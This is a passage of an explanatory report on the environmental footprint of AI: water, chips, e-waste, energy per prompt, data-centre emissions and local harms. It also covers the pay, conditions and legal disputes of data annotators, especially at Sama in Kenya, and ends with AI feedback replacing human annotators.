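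Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more. Defenders point out that the on-site figure is only around 3% of what American golf courses use. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) projects that American AI servers alone will use 731 to 1,125 billion litres a year up to 2030, including water used to generate their electricity. National totals are a poor guide to harm because using a litre of water does much more harm where water is scarce. Operators can use less water on site by switching to air cooling or a closed loop, but this usually takes more electricity.

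### Making the chips and throwing them away

Chip factories build circuits in hundreds of steps, rinsing the silicon with ultrapure water and etching it with fluorinated gases. Some of these gases warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and much of their memory in South Korea, and both places get much of their electricity from coal and gas. Greenpeace East Asia estimated that the electricity used to make AI chips caused about 450,000 tonnes of emissions in 2024, more than four times the 2023 figure.

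NVIDIA has published a figure for the H100's embodied emissions, 1,312 kg for a board of eight chips. That is 164 kg each, close to what Luccioni's team assumed for BLOOM's GPUs, and small compared with the emissions from the electricity the chip will use. With Epoch AI's power factors for Grok 4, one H100 and its share of everything around it draw about 1.28 kW:

five years of electricity = 1.28 kW × 43,800 hours = 56,000 kWh

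emissions = 56,000 kWh × 0.385 kg = 21.6 tonnes

Making the chip adds less than 1% to the emissions from running it. Including its share of the server, at the Luccioni team's figure of 2,500 kg per server, raises this to about 2%. Buildings, idle chips and early replacement add more, and on a very clean grid manufacturing accounts for a much larger share. But for a busy chip on American electricity, most of the emissions come from running it.

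Servers also become waste when faster ones replace them. *E-waste Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang et al., 2024) estimated that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030, and that longer use and recycling could cut this by 16 to 86%. People threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone, so AI's share is modest. The damage depends on where the waste goes, and less than a quarter of the world's electronic waste reaches a documented recycler. Much of the rest ends up with people who burn cables or strip circuit boards by hand.

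### The energy of a prompt

*Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the source of the 0.24 watt-hour figure, divides the energy among the AI chips (58%), the ordinary processors and memory beside them (25%), idle machines kept ready for busy periods (10%) and the data centre's overhead (8%). Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10. The 0.24 figure is a median, so half of all text prompts use more, some of them far more. Altman published no method for his 0.34. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, notes that Epoch AI's independent estimate for GPT-4o, about 0.3, is close to both figures.

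The energy used per answer depends heavily on how many people share a chip. With a compressed model of 70 billion parameters, the chip reads about 35 gigabytes from memory for each token, and Adolf puts the energy for this at 1.1 joules on one type of data-centre memory. If the chip is generating answers for 32 people at once, one read serves them all, and each answer accounts for a thirty-second of that energy.

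In 2022, BLOOM's developers measured about 4 watt-hours per request without this sharing. The 16 GPUs handled only about nine requests a minute and used most of their electricity while waiting for requests. In 2024, Wim Vanderbauwhede, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, estimated from data on BLOOM and GPT-3 that the energy used for search would rise 60 to 70 times if search engines answered every query with a language model.

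The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, considers the same scenario in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). If simple AI queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Vanderbauwhede's multiple was probably too high for a busy modern service, and the amount of energy it multiplies is very small.

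According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. The main reason is the number of tokens. A model that writes 30,000 tokens of working before a 300-token answer generates about a hundred times as many tokens as one that answers directly. An agent that edits a program also reads files, runs tests and feeds the results back into the model, perhaps hundreds of times. Long texts also increase the energy used per token, because the model keeps a separate record of each conversation and reads it at every step. These records fill the chip's memory, so fewer users can share the chip.

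### How many prompts equal a training run

Dividing a run's electricity by 0.34 watt-hours gives the number of ordinary prompts that would use as much. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which turns the answer into days:

| Training run | Electricity | Equivalent prompts | Days of ChatGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 GWh | 3.8 billion | 1.5 |
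| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 90 GWh | 265 billion | 106 |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 310 GWh | 912 billion | 365 |

At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, training Grok 4 used as much electricity as 1.3 trillion prompts. If each task took a hundred times as much energy as an ordinary prompt, about 9 billion tasks would match the training. A popular model will therefore use more electricity serving users than in its final training run, but an expensive model with few users may never do so.

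The published share of AI computing used for inference varies between companies. Google attributed about three fifths of its machine-learning energy to inference in 2019 to 2021, and Meta reported in 2022 that inference took 70% of its AI power capacity. Both were running systems that choose adverts, posts and search results for billions of people. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, by contrast, spent about $2 billion on computing for inference in 2024 and $5 billion on computing for research and development.

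Even if Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per prompt is accurate, chat accounts for only a small share of OpenAI's electricity use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. If they drew half their capacity on average, they used about 5.5 TWh that year. At Altman's figure, 2.5 billion prompts a day would use 0.31 TWh a year, or about 6% of that total. The rest must have gone on training, experiments, images, video and longer tasks, unless the data centres drew less power than assumed.

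Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI divisions of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Recommendation systems and smaller developers used much of the rest.

### Totals for the industry

The larger totals for electricity use differ in what they cover, and headlines often leave this out. The IEA estimates the electricity used by all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments. That total grew by 17% in 2025, while use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The agency expects consumption at the AI-focused sites to triple by 2030. In its November World Energy Outlook, it projected that all data centres would use 1,000 TWh in 2030, slightly more than it had projected earlier, as Asianet Newsable (2026) reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related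 Investment By 2030*. A United Nations University study, described in *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026), also covers all data centres.

A Harvard team instead built its estimate from individual data centres. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, explains that no public list of the largest American data centres existed, so the researchers compiled one of 403 sites and checked each against satellite images. They modelled a range of workloads because they couldn't see how heavily the machines were used, and assigned emissions according to the power plants in each regional grid. They estimated that the sites used 68 to 99 TWh of electricity and were responsible for 21 to 31 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the year to April 2025. The researchers couldn't separate AI from other computing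 at these sites, as EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) points out.

Alex de Vries-Gao, a Dutch researcher, estimated the worldwide power demand of AI alone from the production of AI chips, then applied average carbon intensities from technology companies' reports to estimate emissions. Xiao and colleagues projected the emissions of AI servers in the United States, with a lower bound of 24 million tonnes, or about the emissions of 5 million cars. A widely shared headline gave their range as "24 million cars", which The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* calls a misreading.

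| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Energy | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres, worldwide | 2025 | 485 TWh | |
| IEA | All data centres, worldwide | 2030 | 950 TWh | |
| IEA | All data centres, worldwide | 2035 | | about 350 |
| UN University | All data centres, worldwide | 2030 | 935 TWh | 399 |
| Dominici's team | 403 large US data centres, all uses | 2024–25 | 82 TWh | 25.7 |
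| De Vries-Gao | AI only, worldwide | 2025 | | 33–80 |
| Xiao and colleagues | AI servers only, US | yearly, to 2030 | | 24–44 |

The UN study and the IEA project nearly the same electricity use in 2030 but differ on carbon. The UN figures imply emissions of 0.43 kg per kilowatt-hour. The IEA's 2035 emissions, divided by at least 950 TWh, imply at most 0.37 kg, so the agency must be assuming cleaner power.

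The Harvard total is about what Denmark emits. Dominici also compared it to Michigan's emissions in an Associated Press story, WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), but this looks like a mistake, because Michigan emits several times as much and Dominici's own article makes the comparison with Michigan's electricity use. The estimate is two to three times an earlier one that used 2018 data, so growth since then probably accounts for much of the difference.

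In a less noticed result, the new study put the carbon intensity of data centres' electricity at 314 grams per kilowatt-hour, about 10% below the national average of 348. A 2024 preprint by some of the same researchers, covering 2,132 data centres, had put it 48% above the average, a figure critics still quote. The new study covered fewer, larger sites and used a different method. In both studies, fossil fuels' share of the power was within a couple of points of 54%.

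Other researchers think AI's climate effect is small. Sandle (2026), in *AI's climate cost may be smaller than we think*, presents University of Waterloo research that supports this view. The argument appears in *Watts and Bots* (2025), by Anthony Harding and Juan Moreno-Cruz, who is at Waterloo. They estimated how much AI might raise output in each American industry, then multiplied the extra output by the energy that industry normally uses per unit of output. They arrived at an extra 28 petajoules a year (7.8 TWh), or 0.03% of American energy use, and 0.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

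That is less than a tenth of the electricity the Harvard team found at 403 buildings. The two results are compatible because Harding and Moreno-Cruz studied what would happen if more productive offices and factories did more business, and didn't measure data centres. Their work is good evidence against the fear that AI-driven growth will sharply increase energy use everywhere, but it can't show that the computing itself uses little energy.

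These totals are modest on a world scale. Data centres now emit around 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a figure worked back from the IEA's projection that their emissions will double by 2035. That is about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide from energy, and AI is responsible for part of it. But even de Vries-Gao's lower figure for AI is more than ten times what the Maldives emits. Bender and colleagues' complaint on behalf of people there was premature in 2021, when language models' emissions were tiny, but it has more force now.

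### Who lives with the costs

The clearest local case is xAI's Colossus data centre, which opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It is near Boxtown, a mostly Black and low-income neighbourhood founded by freed slaves. The grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in spring 2025, when none had an air permit. xAI argued that temporary turbines didn't need one, and the county later permitted 15.

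Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which aggravate asthma and help form smog. University of Tennessee researchers used satellite data to find that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79%. Tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the tests were brief and left out ozone, the main component of smog. Neither the researchers nor the city's tests measured harm to health. It is fair to conclude that residents carried an extra risk they had little say in, for a product whose users could be anywhere. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of the original Colossus site, so those users now include Anthropic's customers.

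Memphis isn't a typical location for a data centre. Virginia has 142 of the Harvard team's 403 sites, and the state's main cluster is in Loudoun County, the richest county in the United States by household income. EHN's *Lack of big tech transparency hides reality of data center environmental costs* puts 42% of Americans within five miles of an existing or planned data centre, too large a share for all of them to be poor. But the power stations that supply the servers may be far away from them. *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Ren and others, modelled how the stations' pollution spreads and estimated that the health cost per household in the worst-affected communities, many of them poor, could be up to 200 times that elsewhere. The Harvard team has not yet measured health effects.

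Where data centres are built also depends on which communities can refuse them. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, who are studying American sites from 2010 to 2030, point out that a developer needs local permits and an electricity contract. A town with lawyers and a healthy tax base is better able to refuse or bargain.

Data centres also raise other customers' electricity bills. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from $29 per megawatt-day to $270 for the year from June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's cost to data centres, including some not yet built. Utilities pass the cost on to customers, and poorer households spend a larger share of their income on electricity.

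Demand growth doesn't always have this effect. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that between 2019 and 2024 the states where electricity demand grew most tended to have smaller price rises, because the fixed cost of wires was spread over more sales. Supply was tight in PJM, and the IEA says a large, steady customer can raise prices in those conditions but lower them where there is spare capacity.

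Water use is the most local of AI's environmental effects. Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Bloomberg found in 2025 that about two thirds of the American data centres built or planned since 2022 were in areas of high water stress. Chip factories compete for water too. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland and compensated the farmers, while chip makers kept most of their supply.

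Some claims about local water use are wrong, however. Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* (2025) that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use over a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. The writer Andy Masley found that a confusion of units had inflated the figure about a thousandfold, and Hao corrected it. The data centre would still have used about as much water as a town, in a region with a long drought. After a Chilean court partly reversed the permit in 2024, Google said it would redesign the site to use air cooling.

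### Efficiency and the companies' other replies

Developers answer first that each task keeps using less energy. Google reported that the energy for its median text prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and the IEA estimates that energy per AI task is falling tenfold or more a year. Yet electricity use by AI data centres rose 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold that year, they did about 15 times as much work.

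Economists call this a rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines had made coal more useful and Britain burned more of it. It is hard to prove that efficiency caused the growth in AI, since demand would have risen anyway. But chips are scarce at the moment, and Epoch AI reported that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% in early 2026. As long as demand exceeds supply, a developer who halves the energy of a prompt frees chips for other work, and the data centre uses as much electricity as before. Efficiency could reduce consumption only if demand levelled off or if power supplies capped the number of chips.

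The technology sector is the largest corporate buyer of long-term renewable power contracts, according to IEA (2025) slides for the International Telecommunication Union. A data-centre developer told S&P Global that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all aim to use 100% renewable power, reach net-zero carbon and return more water than they use. Google aims to reach net zero by 2030, and Microsoft aims to remove more carbon than it emits by then.

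Their reported emissions have risen instead. Google's were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and Microsoft had reported a 29% rise since 2020, according to Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Microsoft's rise came largely from building data centres, and contracts for wind power can't cancel the emissions from making the steel, concrete and chips. In *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead*, Bisnow added up the latest figures from six of the largest operators and got 171 million tons, 30 million more than the year before. That total covers whole companies, so it presumably includes emissions from Amazon's delivery vans. It shows that the companies are off course to meet their pledges, but not how much of this is due to AI.

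New projects may be dirtier than old ones. Joshi (2026), a climate writer and critic of the industry, finds in the briefing *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* that fossil fuels are due to supply 70% of the power for a selection of major American projects. Joshi particularly criticises Anthropic, which has published no energy or emissions data and in November 2026 agreed to buy 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators. Joshi estimates that the generators will emit about 6 million tonnes a year. At 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour, this estimate implies running them at full power about 80% of the time, which is reasonable for a main supply but much too high for a backup.

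Anthropic defends gas plants as quick to build and able to follow changes in demand, and it promises to invest in carbon removal. Companies plan more on-site gas power than they will build. The IEA's satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of such projects in the United States had started clearing land or construction. The agency also calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than its demand. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) disputes the need for so much gas, arguing that the United States could meet data-centre demand mainly with clean energy while reducing fossil fuel use. It proposes requiring data centres to add new carbon-free supply instead of buying existing supply.

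To limit the effect on household bills, Microsoft and Anthropic both promised in early 2026 to pay for the grid upgrades their data centres need. The developer who spoke to S&P Global likewise said "we're going to pay our own way". Contracts can make such promises binding. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began to require large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which indicates that much of the demand had been speculative. Even when a data centre pays for grid upgrades, it can still push up the price of power for everyone else on the grid.

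The most ambitious reply is that AI will save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that known applications could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy use and roughly four times what all data centres are likely to consume in 2030. To achieve this, companies would have to overcome barriers such as poor data and a lack of skilled staff. The agency also estimates that economic growth driven by AI could add 1 to 4% to energy demand. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said at the launch of a voluntary clean-power pledge in November 2026 that future savings "cannot excuse rising pollution now". Many of the savings would come from software that controls factories, buildings and power grids, which doesn't need a chatbot or a training run as large as Grok 4's.

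## Annotation work, its pay and its legal disputes

Developers publish even less about the people who annotate their data than about the electricity their data centres use. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, labour researchers, court papers and the workers themselves. The evidence is therefore much better for a few companies, especially Sama in Kenya, than for the industry as a whole.

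### What annotators do

Some annotators label toxic text by reading passages and marking whether they contain, for example, hate speech, violence or sexual abuse. Developers train a classifier on thousands of these labels and use it to block a chatbot's abusive answers or to remove abusive text from training data. The work takes judgement. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, describes an annotator who had to label a story that began with a rape and later left the victim's consent ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers what to do, and the project's documents record no reply.

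Other annotators teach a model how to answer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that the contractors wrote model answers to some prompts. For others they ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and OpenAI used such pairs to train a second model that gives every answer a score:

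probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. So a small amount of human judgement can be very valuable to a developer, though the annotators' backgrounds affect which answers the model learns to prefer.

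As models have improved, developers have hired more experts to set problems. A chemist might write a question that the current model gets wrong, and the right answer. A lawyer might invent a contract dispute and list the points that a good memo should cover. During reinforcement learning, a program or another model marks each of the model's attempts against the answer or the list.

Content moderation is a different job from annotation, though the two often happen in the same offices. Moderators decide whether posts on Facebook or TikTok stay up, while annotators produce data for models. The jobs overlap, since moderators' decisions can also train classifiers and both jobs can involve hours of disturbing material. But moderators brought most of the Kenyan lawsuits, so their experiences are only indirect evidence about people who rank chatbot answers.

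### From the developer to the worker

AI developers employ few of their annotators directly. Sama, based in San Francisco, hired people on fixed-term contracts to work in its offices in Kenya and Uganda. Scale AI and Surge AI recruit mainly through websites with other names (Remotasks and Outlier for Scale, DataAnnotation for Surge) and treat the people who sign up as independent contractors. Mercor, a newer company, recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals for developers' projects.

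When annotation is outsourced, the developer typically writes the instructions and judges the results, while the contractor sets the pay and handles complaints. Workers have often signed confidentiality agreements and may not know which company the work is for. When TIME asked about conditions at Sama, OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Many of the legal disputes are about whether a company that controls the work can leave those responsibilities to its contractor.

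### How a quoted rate shrinks

Suppose a website pays annotators $2.50 for each answer they check and estimates that each takes ten minutes, so the advertised rate is $15 an hour. One annotator checks 1,200 answers over ten weeks, but each takes her 12 minutes because the instructions are long. The client rejects a tenth of her work and doesn't pay for it. She spends another six hours a week waiting for tasks and reading new guidelines. When the project ends, she spends 20 hours on applications and unpaid tests before the next one starts. In total, she earns $2,700 for 320 hours, or about $8.44 an hour.

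| | Hours | Pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 200 | $3,000 | $15.00 |
| Each task takes 12 minutes | 240 | $3,000 | $12.50 |
| The client rejects a tenth of the work | 240 | $2,700 | $11.25 |
| Six hours a week of waiting and reading | 300 | $2,700 | $9.00 |
| Finding the next project | 320 | $2,700 | $8.44 |

An American classified as an independent contractor also pays the employer's half of payroll tax, about 7% of earnings. This leaves $7.84, even though the client has paid the promised $2.50 for every accepted answer.

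The example is invented, but the share of unpaid time is typical. The annotator has 80 unpaid hours for 240 paid hours on tasks, or 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, found the same average in a 2017 survey of 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small tasks on five websites. They averaged $4.43 an hour on paid tasks. Counting unpaid time, they averaged $3.31 an hour, and half made less than $2.16.

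*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) used software logs of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, so its estimate doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Both studies covered all kinds of online tasks in the years before chatbots. Rates for language-model work have often been higher since, but workers lose paid time in much the same ways.

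### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama began labelling text for OpenAI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. About three dozen workers in Nairobi worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo based the TIME report on interviews with four of them and hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Junior annotators, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170 at the time), plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. After tax they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the people who checked their work could make up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, but a legal minimum normally applies before tax, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

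Sama disputed much of this. Its spokesperson said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but did not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. The spokesperson also said that the $12.50 covered offices, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders as well as wages. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama gave the number as 70. At 250 passages, an annotator has about two minutes for each, enough to read roughly 540 words. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, so annotators could have met that quota only if most passages were short.

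The four workers told Perrigo that the job had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. One described recurring visions of a scene he had read. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty.

The sums were small for OpenAI, which was discussing a valuation of $29 billion when the report appeared. The company valued the work at about $150,000, enough for about 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. The workers would have taken home roughly $16,000 to $24,000 in total for those hours, and doubling that would have cost about the same amount again, plus tax.

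Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It had started collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot, and said it stopped when OpenAI's instructions turned out to include illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Sama's managers told employees that the contracts were cancelled because of an earlier TIME article about the firm's Facebook moderators.

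### Fairwork's assessments of Sama

Sama had long marketed itself as an ethical company that lifts people out of poverty, and in 2023 it invited Fairwork, the labour-standards project, to inspect its East African offices. Fairwork scores companies out of ten, with two points for each of five principles. Sama at first got no points. It then made or promised 24 changes, which raised the score to five. In the follow-up, Fairwork (2025) gave it three:

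| Principle | 2023, after the changes | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |

Fairwork gave some of the 2023 points for promises. In 2025 it counted only promises that Sama had kept, and it could not confirm seven of the 24, so the lower score doesn't mean that the job got worse. By then, contracts lasted as long as the projects they were for, and Sama had stopped using screen-monitoring software and adopted a policy on the right to join a union. But it recognised no independent union, and some workers said they were afraid to organise.

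Sama lost a point for pay because its lowest wage was not a living wage, which is enough for a worker and their dependants to live decently. Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants. In August 2025 it raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3%, to 30,805 shillings ($238). That is 47% more than the basic salary on the OpenAI project, but Kenyan prices rose by roughly a quarter in the meantime.

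Salaried annotators go unpaid for some of their time too. Workers told Fairwork that they corrected tasks, attended meetings and finished their daily targets outside paid hours, and Sama then changed its overtime policy to count such time. On a 45-hour week, a salary of $238 a month comes to $1.22 an hour before tax, and five unpaid hours a week reduce it to $1.10. Between contracts, workers went on the "bench", waiting for renewal without wages or benefits. Two months on the bench would cut average income over the year to under $200 a month. As of October 2025, Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, however long they had worked there, and paid no severance when a contract expired.

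Sama refused Fairwork access to the Kenyan and Ugandan sites and would not allow a survey of all staff, so Fairwork interviewed 32 workers it found through unions, other contacts and a public appeal. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The findings about contracts and salary floors are stronger because Sama supplied evidence for them.

### Meta's contracts and the end of Sama

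Sama had two roles at Meta, one of which was moderating Facebook posts for much of Africa. It stopped moderating content in March 2023 and cut about 200 jobs. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one moderator who had taught science at a university in his home country. Weeks after starting, he saw his friends' faces in the material he was moderating.

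Meta's later contract with Sama was for AI annotation. According to AI Directory, workers said they had to review sensitive videos recorded by people wearing Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan* (2026) describes the videos as showing users in bathrooms and during sexual activity. Meta paused the work in March 2026 and then ended the contract, saying that Sama did not meet its standards. The order of events is consistent with retaliation against workers who spoke out, but also with a client dropping a supplier after a privacy scandal.

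On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, more than a third of the 3,000 or so people it had employed in Kenya the year before. It had tried and failed to keep the Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Shopifreaks reported that staff were given six days' notice. Kenya's Employment Act requires a month's notice or a month's wages instead, and severance of at least 15 days' pay for each full year of service. An annotator with two years' service on the lowest salary would therefore get about $240 in severance.

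Sama promised counselling and said that it would continue annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Seven months later, on 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had written to its creditors to say it was closing down and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits, but losing a client that supported a third of its Kenyan jobs probably contributed.

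### Pay and conditions elsewhere

Scale AI had at least 10,000 people working through Remotasks in the Philippines in 2023, according to a Washington Post investigation. Of 36 workers the newspaper interviewed, 34 said the company had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work they had finished. Scale replied that delays were very rare. In March 2024, Remotasks closed to workers in Kenya with almost no warning, leaving them with no one to bargain with and no contract to enforce.

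In 2024, DAIR and two German research institutions launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, which asked annotators and moderators in several countries to investigate their own workplaces. Its first 15 researchers presented their findings in reports, films and comics. These accounts are good evidence of what can happen and how it feels, but not of how common an experience is. In one contribution, the Kenyan annotator Michael Geoffrey Asia describes working as the human behind AI sex chatbots. Koebler (2026) recounts in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography before starting that second job, and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

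Some data workers in rich countries also have low and uncertain pay. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay when no tasks were available. Dissatisfied workers may be more likely to answer a union's survey, but $15 an hour is close to the bottom of what American companies advertise for this work.

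Experts earn far more per hour. Surge AI's DataAnnotation site has advertised rates starting at $20 an hour for general work and $40 for programming or mathematics. Mercor said in October 2025 that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour.

| Workers | Pay per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Junior Sama annotators on the OpenAI project, 2021–22 | $1.32–1.44 after tax | Payslips and interviews |
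| Workers on five small-task websites, 2017 | $2.16 (median, with unpaid time) | ILO survey of 3,500 |
| American data workers, 2025 | $15 (median) | Union survey of 160 |
| DataAnnotation, general work | from $20 | Company's advertised rate |
| Mercor contractors, 2025 | over $85 (average) | Company statement |

A high hourly rate need not mean a high income. Mercor also said that it had about 30,000 contractors and paid them $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, that is about 17,600 hours of work a day, or 35 minutes each. The average contractor would earn about $18,000 a year, though presumably some worked full time and many had no work. Rates can also drop suddenly. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that had paid around 5,000 people $21 an hour, and offered many of them similar work at $16.

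American workers have mostly challenged this in court by arguing that they are employees. Former Scale contractors filed suits over pay and classification in December 2024 and January 2025, and a Surge contractor brought a similar case in May 2025. An employee in California must get at least the state's minimum wage for every hour worked, which can include time spent waiting or training, while an independent contractor need not. To classify somebody as a contractor, a Californian company generally has to prove all of the following:

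- The worker is free from its control.
- The work is outside its usual business.
- The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

A company that sells annotated data will find it hard to show that annotation is outside its usual business. Its better defence is procedural, because many contractors have agreed to settle disputes individually in private arbitration. Scale and Surge both deny breaking the law. A federal investigation into Scale's pay practices ended in May 2025 without a penalty.

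### Whether a low wage is better than none

Companies that use this labour argue that it pays better than the local alternatives and that critics who drive clients away leave workers worse off. A randomised trial of Sama's programme in Nairobi supports the first claim. People whom Sama trained and referred for jobs later earned about 40% more on average than a control group (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021). Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of wages, since Sama's recruits might have done well anyway. Kenya's government also wants the work. Official youth unemployment is 11.9%, and President Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT services.

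The end of the OpenAI contracts supports the second claim. When managers explained that they wanted to protect staff from such material, one annotator replied that "it was a way to provide for our families". Most of the team moved to projects without the $70 monthly bonus, and the others lost their jobs. The bonus had made up 29% of a junior annotator's basic pay and bonus combined. Far more people are in that position after the 2026 redundancies and the liquidation.

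Few critics deny any of this. They reply that a better contract was also possible. A deal that benefits both sides can still be unfair if one side has so few alternatives that it must accept almost anything. Sama's workers could earn more than their neighbours, but several told Fairwork that they still had to borrow to get through the month. One said that management had answered calls for higher pay or shorter hours with "You have a choice; you can quit."

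It is less clear whether Sama could have paid more on its own, because a contractor that raises its prices may lose the work to a rival in another country. Remotasks showed how quickly a company can leave. That risk limits contractors, but OpenAI could have doubled the take-home pay on its project for about $20,000. If developers set a minimum wage for all their suppliers, no supplier would lose business by paying it. Fairwork now offers developers certification on this basis and asks them to write its standards into their contracts.

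Higher pay would not deal with the psychological harm. The best evidence comes from a Kenyan psychiatrist, who diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the moderators suing Meta and Sama. The assessments were for a lawsuit, had no comparison group and covered people who had watched videos of killings and abuse, so they can't show how often text annotators fall ill. All four people in Perrigo's report described lasting distress, but they were about a tenth of the team. Labelling extreme material seems to carry a serious risk that ranking recipes or checking code does not, and a $70 bonus seems acceptable only if workers know the risk beforehand and can stop without losing their jobs.

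### AI feedback in place of annotators

Developers need fewer human annotators if a language model can judge answers as well as people can. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model compared pairs of answers against a list of written principles, and its choices replaced human rankings of which answers were less harmful. People still judged which answers were helpful. *RLAIF* (Lee et al., 2023) tested AI feedback on a model that wrote summaries. People preferred its summaries to those of an earlier version 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained with human feedback. The difference was not significant, and the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

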